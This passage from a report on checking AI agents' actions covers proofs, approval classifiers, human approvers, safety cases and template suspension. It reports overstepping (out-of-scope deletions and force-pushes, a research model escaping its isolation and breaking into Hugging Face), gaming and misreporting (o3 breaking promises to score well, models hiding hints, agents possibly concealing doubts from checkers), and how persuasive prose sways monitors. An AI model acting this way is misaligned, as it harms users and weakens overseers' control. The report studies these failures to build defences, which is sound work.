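- One side may propose clauses that look reasonable but favour it in ways the other side does not notice.
- An agent may run out of time to find a proof even though one exists.
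- The company that runs the agent's language model sees whatever the agent sends it, even if every tool call has a proof.
- A service may break its commitments, and compensation may not undo the harm.
- Two parties could use an enforceable contract against outsiders, for example to make a threat more credible.
- The cost of writing contracts and finding proofs may exclude smaller users.

### Whether a hotel suits a family

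Some conditions, such as whether a hotel suits a family, have no useful formal definition. For these, the two sides appoint an expert when they sign the contract, and both accept its verdict as true for the purposes of the contract. The expert can be a person or a language model with a fixed prompt. In the example, a model rates each hotel from photos and reviews.

The agent then has to prove only that the recorded rating is at least 7, which is easy to check. But the proof is no evidence that the rating is right. If the expert gave the Belvedere an 8 because of flattering photos, the booking would have a valid proof and the family might still hate the hotel.

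Recording each verdict prevents the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a high score, but a hotel can still write its description to get a higher score from the model. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing a proposed expert on borderline and misleading examples, and fixing in advance what evidence it receives. Appointing an expert mainly settles whose judgement applies, which is useful when two parties might otherwise argue about it later.

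### Certificates that hide the evidence

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic certificate to an action to prove that it meets an agreed policy. The recipient could check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation and, if necessary, without seeing the private data behind it.

The method turns the policy into arithmetic. A true statement has the value 0, and a false one has a positive value.

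| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| a = b | (a − b)² |
| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P × Q |
| P holds for every item on a list | The sum of P's values over the list |

This works because none of the values can be negative, so a sum is 0 only if every part is 0. A product is 0 if either factor is. Suppose a company numbers its approved recipients 1 and 2. The policy "the recipient r is 1 or 2" becomes (r − 1)² × (r − 2)². For recipient 2 the value is 1 × 0 = 0, so the action passes. For recipient 5 it is 16 × 9 = 144, so no valid certificate should exist.

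The policy can also require the steps that led to a result. In Gabbay's example of calculating powers, the correct statement 2² = 4 fails if the supporting steps, 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, are missing from the data.

Cryptographic software then produces a certificate that some data exist for which the whole formula equals 0. A false certificate has a very small chance of passing. In the "zero-knowledge" version, the recipient does not see the private part of the data. A company's agent could, for example, prove to a supplier that an order was within its spending limit without revealing the limit.

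These certificates are narrower than the proofs in the Airlock. The Airlock's obligation covers every outcome that a tool's model allows, whereas Gabbay's certificate shows only that a formula holds for data the agent supplied. If the agent invented a merge list for the 14 branches, the certificate could still be valid unless the policy also required the server's signature on the list. Hiding the data makes an invented list harder for others to notice. Gabbay also stresses that a certificate does not show that the policy was good or that the software translated it correctly.

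Nobody yet knows how much work the certificates would take, because Gabbay leaves measurements to future work. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal puts the overhead at about 3% for a compiler from the company Succinct that adds zero-knowledge to one family of proof systems. That overhead is the extra work needed to hide the data, on top of the work of producing the proof.

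### What proofs cost now

Until recently, formal proofs took so much work that people wrote them for only a few critical programs. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One kind of proof shows that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This property is weaker than the one proved for seL4, which covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, but proving it by hand for so many libraries would have taken far too much work.

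Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. No person could review that much, but a program checks the proofs, so people need to read only the statements proved and the definitions those statements use.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

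A smaller example took an amount of work closer to the family's budget. *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, by the blockchain developer category.xyz, describes a proof that any transaction the company's network accepts will be able to pay its fees when it runs. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company guesses that it would take less than one with current agents.

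All of these are large proofs needed only once, so a few days' wait does not matter. An agent needs a small proof for each call, possibly within seconds. Many of these small proofs should be easy, because Lean can do routine arithmetic automatically and a module can supply ready-made results, such as the maximum a payment tool can charge. The reports don't measure how quickly a model can prove the harder ones.

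Specifications have probably not become easier to write to the same extent. "Never crashes with a memory error" means much the same for every library, so a few definitions cover many libraries, but "deletes only the branches the user meant" has no standard definition, and somebody would have to write one.

### Where doubts go

A formal proof has no defeaters inside its model. Once the agent has proved from the ledger and the payment model that a booking keeps the total below €2,000, no new fact can make that inference wrong. Anyone who doubts the action has to challenge something outside the proof, such as the provider's charging limits or the choice of clauses. In a per-action argument, the approver may accept that the user asked for the deletion but still withdraw the verdict when somebody raises D1, the doubt about local branches.

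Ciliberto and colleagues address those doubts in an assurance case. Its claims are the theorems' assumptions, broken down into conditions that a particular person or company can support. Each condition gets one or more of four labels: it is proved, a named party is responsible for it, testing or monitoring reduces the risk, or everyone accepts the risk.

This division of labour makes sense when the same doubts apply to every call. People can spend weeks examining a payment provider's limits, and the agent can then prove that thousands of payments stay within them. It also prevents some harm that builds up over many permitted actions, since a clause can limit a running total.

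The method is less suited to doubts about one particular request, such as D1, which concerns what a user meant by four words. A contract could refer that question to an expert, but the proof would then depend on the expert's reading of the message, and the approver would still want to know why that reading was right. For the branches, a mixture seems better. The agent could prove from the server's records that all 14 are merged, and use an ordinary argument, open to defeaters, for the claim that the user asked for the deletion.

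A proof can also be unrelated to the agent's motives. If the expert had rated the Belvedere 7, the agent could have booked it for the commission and still proved that the booking kept to the contract.

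## Whether the approver should read the agent's own reasons

Persuasive wording can sway an approver who reads an ordinary argument, whether a person or a language model, but it can't make a proof checker accept a bad proof. Developers of coding agents disagree about how to handle this. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the model that approves its actions, while OpenAI lets its approving model read some of them.

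The agent's reasons are useful mainly because they show the approver where to look. Suppose a user types "cancel my job" and the agent asks to cancel job abc123 on a shared computing cluster. An approver with only the message and the command can't tell whether the agent looked up that job ID or made it up, a limitation that Anthropic accepts in its own design. An agent that gave its reasons could point to the query that returned the ID, and the approver could open the result.

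Reasons also expose assumptions. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the agent had picked the job with the most similar name. If it had written that down, the approver could have seen that the job might belong to somebody else and refused until the agent showed who owned it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners already rely on logs and reasoning traces to understand what an agent has done.

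### How a fluent reason can do harm

An approver who reads the agent's reasons might approve a bad action because the reasons are well written. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that writes "this target is definitely agent-owned". An approver with no other information about who owns the target may believe it.

Language models are very good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. On political issues, AI models shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

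The result is a good argument for limiting the length of an agent's reasons, although none of these conversations was about approving a computer command. A limit would only partly solve the problem, since the coached debaters still shifted opinions by 9.7 points.

Models that act as approvers have their own weaknesses. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how language models judge sources and found that they responded to language that sounded methodical but did not discount impossible statistics. Letting the models reason before answering did not fix this.

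Writing reasons may make an agent's choices worse. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much private data agents retrieve beyond what a request needs, such as a transaction history when the user only asked for a balance. Asking four models to justify each planned call raised a score for unnecessary access by 9%. Asking them to remove unjustified calls, without writing justifications, lowered it by 36%. Doing both lowered it by 43%, but the agents also left out slightly more of the calls they needed. Zhang and colleagues think the models treated a reason as permission to act. If so, an agent that has to write an argument could behave worse than one that doesn't, unless a later step can reject the call.

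### A classifier that does not get the agent's reasons

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, replaces the user as approver. It works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a yes or no, and the classifier then reasons at more length about anything the filter flagged. In Anthropic's first published design, both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue for its own action, and removes tool output because it may contain a prompt injection.

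Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Actions | Number | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

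An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, which lowered its performance on the overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the decision through its framing. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and because it added the messages and the tool results at the same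 time, we can't tell which of them lowered performance.

### Consent that did not cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted consent that was too narrow for the action. For example, it accepted "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as consent to a force-push, which overwrites existing history on the server. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Withholding the agent's reasons could not prevent these mistakes, because the classifier made them without seeing those reasons. The users' messages were genuine but gave weak support for the claim of consent, as with "clean up old branches".

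An independent test found the same weakness in three products. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The agents sometimes acted on targets outside the permitted scope. Claude Code's approver allowed 13 of 24 such actions (54%), Codex's allowed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's allowed 28 of 35 (80%). Each approver judged only its own agent's actions, so these rates don't rank the products.

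The approvers don't deserve all the blame for these misses. The benchmark's requests were deliberately vague, and 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, such as a rule that the user meant only their own files. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code. The approvers also blocked fewer permitted actions.

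Yang and colleagues then varied the tool outputs separately, using one checking procedure with nine models. When the requests did not state the rules, adding the outputs did not help. The miss rate was 58% without them and 62% with them. When the requests stated the rules, adding the outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The drop was largest for job cancellations, where the command contains only a number, from 60% to 4%. An approver can use a record well if it is given the standard the record has to meet. In a per-action argument, the claim can state that standard, provided the agent doesn't set it for itself.

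An approver may correctly judge that an action lacks consent and still approve it. With the rules stated, Codex's approver rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. Its rationales for nearly all of these approvals mentioned that the effect was small, limited or reversible. A checker that required the consent claim to be true would not have let a limited effect make up for missing consent.

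### What other approvers read

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the approver in Codex, describes a model that reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and outputs. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can run its own read-only checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the model approved 99.1% of real requests and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager ones. The resulting miss rate of 9.7% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real incidents. They also report that their own testers misled the approver in some cases, but don't say whether the agent's messages played a part.

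Anthropic has since given its classifier more information, though not the agent's prose. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier now receives the current state of the repository before a Git command that could discard work. The classifier also checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination. Additions of this kind were the main change Anthropic made after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The new information comes from the system, so the approver gets more evidence without having to trust the agent.

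### How carefully people read

People who approve actions by hand are a weak baseline. In Anthropic's latest figures, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Since most prompts are harmless, the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment, published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early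 in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and someone guarding a company's live database would probably be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier is known to be weak at judging whether vague consent covers an action. But the gap is so large that routine human approval would be hard to defend as the safer choice.

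*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear.

Better information seems to help approvers, and it doesn't have to come from the agent. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file that it built from invoice data the user wanted kept private. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

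| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to recorded events | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

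The statement of the consequence resembles a claim with evidence beneath it, except that monitoring software would write it from recorded events and never use the agent's account. The estimated difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. With only 20 people per prompt, that difference could be chance. The volunteers also saw far more bad requests than a real user would, which probably kept them alert.

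### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

An agent can give a true reason that isn't why it acted. Researchers usually test for this by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model mentions it. Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check both the reasoning and the answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of the cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its private reasoning but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time. Some models do much worse. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its private reasoning and in none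 of its answers.

Exact percentages deserve some caution because they depend on who or what does the scoring. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to score how often models acknowledged the hints, and the methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

Agents get much of their information from tools, and this seems to make their reasoning less open. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the model's private reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when identical text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did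 not reliably close the gap.

Models are more reliable about what they will do than about why. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their actions. When a program searched free text for the decision, it found mismatch rates of 26.4% and 22.0% for two models. The rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8% when the agents put the decision in a labelled field. Most of the apparent mismatches came from misreading the prose, which is a reason to use structured fields.

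In a per-action argument, the agent's sincerity matters only for claims that no outside record can settle. If the server's records show that a branch is merged, the agent's reasons for deleting it don't change that. A checker should give no weight as evidence to a claim that no record can settle, such as an agent's statement that it considered whether the user meant local branches and decided they didn't.

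### Claims and pointers without the prose

Defenders of per-action arguments have a good reply to Anthropic's worry, which is that the approver does not need the agent's prose. The argument can be cut down to claims in a fixed wording, each with a pointer to a record. For the branch deletion, an assurance that the user "implicitly approved" it would become two fields:

- Claim: the user asked to delete these 14 remote branches.
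- Record: message 3 in this session.

If message 3 were displayed beside the command, the approver would compare "clean up old branches" with a list of 14 remote branches. There is no field for the word "implicitly", which was the main thing that made the agent's reasons persuasive.

The agent would still choose which records to cite and which doubts to mention, so it could present a one-sided case, as Leveson says human authors do. Evidence requirements written in advance, like PRIME's, would limit this. The approver also has to judge whether the record supports the claim, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its known mistakes on that kind of question.

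Anthropic's experiment did not test this reply. It compared a transcript that omitted the agent's messages and the tool results with one that included both. No version gave the classifier short claims that pointed to particular records.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports the closest published test. Fifteen language models judged 23 requests in which the action differed from what the user wanted, and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the mismatched requests when they judged from the agent's description alone, and 98% when they judged from a card that trusted software had filled in from the actual tool call. With the card, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none from the description alone. Most of those refusals were due to placeholder text in the test materials, and without them the rate would have been about 2%.

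The card also showed the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. This suggests that an agent's reasons do little harm when the approver can see the real action beside them. The result does not contradict Anthropic's finding, because the bad requests differed from the task in ways visible on the card. An explanation can persuade more easily when the approver has to judge how far a vague request extends.

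People may also react differently from these models. Kodathala and colleagues had no human participants, but they simulated an approver that believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time when the card included the agent's explanation and 5% of the time when it didn't. Real people presumably fall between this simulated approver and the language models.

A cautious design could use the agent's prose only as grounds for blocking an action. One approver would decide from the tool call, the user's messages and the cited records. If it accepted, another model would read everything the agent had written, and could block the action but not approve it. The agent then couldn't win approval by writing persuasively, but its writing could still reveal a problem. Anthropic makes the related point that blocking actions and monitoring an agent's reasoning catch different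 failures.

### Training agents to pass the checker

All of these designs become less reliable if developers train the agent to get its actions approved. Companies improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do the task well or just to produce whatever the grader scores highly.

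Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

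| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version could keep its promise, and usually did when it believed that honesty would score well.

Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader, so a checker for safety arguments would qualify too. If a developer rewarded an agent whenever the checker accepted its argument, the agent might learn to stop recording doubts, because under the Assurance 2.0 rules a doubt blocks the action only if it is recorded and unanswered. This is a prediction, because the experiment used unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 and did not involve safety arguments. This could also happen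 by accident if a developer trained on successful sessions, since agents finish fewer tasks when their calls are refused.

The obvious precaution is to keep the checker's verdict out of the reward. A developer could instead run the actions in a simulation, penalise those that cause harm, and reward doubts that turn out to be justified. The developer could also keep a second checker that is not used in training. If the approval rate rose with the first checker but not with the second, the agent would probably be learning to satisfy the first. A more direct test, using the method applied to o3, is to give two copies of an agent opposite beliefs about what the checker accepts and see whether they report different doubts about the same deletion.

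## Moving from arguments about a system to decisions in operation

A test of whether an agent hides doubts from its checker tells engineers about the agent in general, so they would record the result in the safety case for the whole system. If the result were bad, the company would also want to pause the next deletion the agent attempts, which it can't do with a document that people revise a few times a year. Most research on linking safety cases to running systems concerns robots, vehicles and farm machinery, although AI companies have recently started to write safety cases too.

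### How the two kinds of argument differ

| | Safety case for a system | Per-action argument | Does the difference help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Engineers | The agent, perhaps with a template | No. The agent's judgement is what the approver doubts. |
| Reviewer | Regulators or independent assessors | A program or a model, occasionally a person | Partly. A program never skips a check, but it won't notice a missing hazard. |
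| Time available | Months or years | Seconds or minutes | No. It leaves little time to look for doubts. |
| Number produced | One, with revisions | Possibly thousands a day | Partly. Nobody can read them all, but a company can measure how often they are wrong. |
| Evidence | Tests and analyses that predict behaviour | Current records about a named object | Yes. A program can look most of it up. |
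| Cost of an error | Possibly many deaths | Usually one bad action | Yes, unless the action is irreversible or the errors add up. |

The most useful difference may be the large number of arguments. Aircraft accidents are too rare to show how often safety cases are wrong. A company with 10,000 deletion arguments could pick 200 at random, have people investigate each one thoroughly, and estimate the error rate within a week or two.

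The change of author is the most harmful difference, although templates reduce the harm.

### Earlier ways of checking an argument during operation

Certifiers traditionally want to see the finished software and all the evidence for it before anyone uses it, which is impossible if the software adapts after delivery. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), Rushby proposed keeping the safety argument but postponing some of the checking. If the argument depends on an assumption that engineers cannot confirm in advance, a monitor can test it while the system runs.

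Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp worked on machines that are first connected during operation, such as a tractor and a baler from different manufacturers, where the baler controls the tractor's speed. Nobody can certify every possible pair beforehand. Their conditional safety certificates, which they described in 2013, state what each machine guarantees and what the other must provide for those guarantees to hold. Engineers write the certificates during development. When somebody connects the machines, software compares one machine's requirements with the other's guarantees and works out what the pair can safely do. If the tractor's guarantees are too weak, the baler might have to leave speed control to the driver.

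ENTRUST, which Radu Calinescu and colleagues published in 2018, is for systems that change their own configuration. One example is an underwater vehicle that can adjust its speed and switch its sensors on and off. If a sensor deteriorates, the software uses mathematical models of the vehicle to find a configuration that still meets the requirements. It then adds the results to a partly completed GSN argument, so the new configuration has its own assurance case.

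In a dynamic assurance case, the argument stays in place while monitors update the verdict on parts of it.

| Approach | What people fix beforehand | What the system decides while running |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime certification | The argument, and the assumptions to monitor | Whether those assumptions hold |
| Conditional safety certificates | Each machine's guarantees and needs | Which guarantees hold for this combination |
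| ENTRUST | The requirements, the models and the argument template | Which setting meets the requirements, and the evidence for it |
| Dynamic assurance case | The argument, the monitors and their thresholds | Which claims still have support |

ENTRUST is probably the closest of these to a template for deleting branches, because the system completes an argument whose reasoning people have already settled. But in these approaches a sensor or a calculation can supply most of the missing facts, and it is harder to measure what a user meant by "clean up old branches".

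### Claims that reopen

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single process for keeping an assurance case current. Its example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures the radiation at each. Claims in the robot's GSN argument carry labels naming the monitors that check them. Some monitors test assumptions, such as those about sensor data, while others track a confidence score. If an assumption fails, or the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as reopened.

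Engineers then have to renew the evidence. Each claim has an estimate of how much work that would take, and an analysis sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. A program can rerun the checks that take little work, while people review the difficult claims. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the stage before operation, in which software rewrites parts of the argument when verification results change. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype that evaluates an assurance case using data from operation, and apply their method to an underwater vehicle.

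Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to the most capable AI models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They proposed linking claims to indicators that a company measures continually, so that software can identify which claims need revision. AI systems may need this more than aircraft do. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that many applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. The safety case can then go out of date even if the company using the model changes nothing.

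In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), Zhao attaches machine-readable claims to datasets, models and tools. Each claim includes a measured value, the test conditions, and a hash of the item tested. Rules specify how to combine the claims when developers combine the parts. For example, if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a cautious rule gives the pair a score of 0.6.

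A claim may also have to change form. "This dataset contains no personal information" is either true or false, but for a model trained on the dataset, Zhao replaces it with a score for how well the model resists attempts to find out what was in its training data. The combined claims form a safety case that software keeps up to date and uses to block unsuitable versions. The software makes one decision per release, whereas an agent may take thousands of actions between releases.

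### Safety cases at AI laboratories

Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that safety cases could be useful both to AI companies regulating themselves and to governments. In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan still called the debate about safety cases "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI had a practical reason to take up safety cases after July 2026, when one of its research models got around the controls isolating it from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

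OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models develop new and complex behaviour as they improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review the argument, each able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety argument in their performance reviews, which might discourage reviews in name only, like the one the Nimrod received.

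In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff who use the coding agent Codex must normally also use Auto-review, which judges risky actions one at a time. OpenAI therefore assesses both whole systems and single actions. If the two were linked, a failed assumption in the safety review could change what Auto-review accepts.

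An incident in September shows why the link should be automatic. An agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue 900 in that time.

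OpenAI now has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores each permission to run before checking it again. If the control fails, output from frontier research models stops.

### A standing case with templates

To connect the two levels, specialists could write a standing case, a safety case that remains in force between actions, arguing that the company's templates, checker and sources of evidence are adequate. People would review it at length, perhaps including outsiders such as the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. For each consequential action, the agent would only fill in a template, and the checker would accept or reject the result.

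For the branches, part of the standing case might look like this:

| Node | Content |
|---|---|
| T0 | The template for deleting remote branches is adequate. |
| T1 | Its conditions cover the known ways in which a deletion can cause harm. |
| T2 | The server's activity record shows everything that uses a branch. |
| T3 | The checker applies the rules correctly. |
| D2 | Doubt about T2: automated builds read branches without appearing in the record. |

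Every argument for a deletion would include T0 beside the usual claims, that the user asked for the deletion (C1), each branch is merged (C2) and nobody else is using them (C3). As a logic program, with the evidence for the other claims left out:

```
c0 :- c1, c2, c3, t0.
t0 :- t1, t2, t3.
t2 :- log_audit_passed, -d2.
```

The Assurance 2.0 rules then need no additions to handle suspension. Suppose an engineer discovers that automated builds don't appear in the activity record and files D2. T2 becomes unsupported, so T0 does too, and so does the top claim of every deletion that uses the template. The checker holds those deletions until somebody refutes D2 or changes the template. The agent must not be able to edit the standing case, or it could remove D2.

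Somebody still has to find D2, but they have days rather than seconds to do it, and the same is true of most doubts. The agent would still have to look for doubts about a particular request, such as whether the user meant only local branches.

### When to suspend a template

How much to suspend depends on which part of the standing case is in doubt.

| What happens | What to suspend |
|---|---|
| A deletion meets every condition but still breaks a build. | The branch-deletion template |
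| Engineers find that the activity record has gaps. | Every template that uses the activity record |
| The checker accepts a faulty argument that a tester planted. | Every template |
| The company switches the agent to a new model. | Every template that relies on the agent's judgement, until testers repeat the tests |

The standing case should have a separate claim for each template. If one claim covered all the templates, any of these events would stop all of the agent's consequential work, and engineers would soon be tempted to ignore small doubts.

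A template should be suspended automatically when there are serious doubts, because people may be asleep or busy. Under a similar rule in OpenAI's guidelines, the affected training run should pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A checker that stored a template's status to save time would have the same short delay as OpenAI's central control, so it should look up the status before each irreversible action.

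The company should also check past deletions. Since each per-action argument lists its evidence, a program could find every deletion that relied on the faulty record, and engineers could restore the branches that mattered. OpenAI similarly wants developers to be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models.

Deciding when to lift a suspension is harder. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a long search of the literature on pausing AI development. The search found many thresholds for taking action but, outside security, no numbers or solid framework for when a company may resume. The closest was a proposal by Alaga and Schuett, which sets a higher bar for resuming than for stopping but does not define what counts as adequate.

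A template is much smaller than a training programme, so its owners can be more specific. They might require a refutation of the doubt that caused the suspension, a new test that reproduces the problem, and approval from someone who did not write the template.

### Why evidence may not carry over

A standing case rests partly on tests of the agent, and their results apply only to the system that was tested. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a ledger that lists each requirement, the evidence about it, and the exact deployment that produced the evidence. (A trajectory is the complete record of one run of an agent.) A deployment consists of the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions, and the environment, including the users. Changing any of these may change how the agent behaves.

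Huang examined 456 published runs of a telephone company's customer-service agent, which was based on a Claude model from early 2025. One rule forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after a record has shown that the line's contract has ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark counted 22 of those 30 as successes because it scored only the outcome.

A gate, a program that can block tool calls before they run, would have blocked all 30. With the gate installed, the rule therefore holds in every run, provided that every relevant call goes through the gate and the record of the ended contract is available when the gate checks the call.

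The agent had also followed seven other rules without exception in the original runs. The ledger rejects the combined claim that an agent with the gate follows all eight, because nobody has run the agent with the gate. After the gate refuses an action, the agent might do something it never did before, such as trying another way to restore the line. Installing a safety control can therefore make earlier evidence about the agent inapplicable.

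Taken strictly, this would require a company to repeat every test after every prompt edit, and Abeywickrama and colleagues note that methods for judging the effects of a change already tend to be too pessimistic. Huang allows evidence to transfer if somebody supplies an argument that it still applies. Such an argument would often be easy to make for a checker that compares branch names, because its answers don't depend on which model wrote the command, but much harder for the claim that an agent usually notices ambiguous requests.

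### Actions that are harmless singly

An action can be acceptable on its own but harmful in combination with others. Suppose two agents are tidying the same server, and branches A and B contain the only two copies of some work. One agent proposes deleting A because B has a copy, and the other proposes deleting B because A has one. Both arguments are true when the checker reads the records. If the checker approves both deletions before either one runs, the agents will delete both copies.

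In this case, the checker should reserve the evidence by refusing any argument for deleting B once an approved deletion depends on it. Formal contracts can prevent some other combinations by limiting a running total, such as money spent. Both methods require somebody to have foreseen the kind of harm.

Huang's data include failures that develop more gradually. In one run, the agent had to fix a messaging fault with six causes. No action in its 107 steps lacked support, but it still failed to fix the fault. Huang applied several checks to the 456 runs, one after another:

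| Check added | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|
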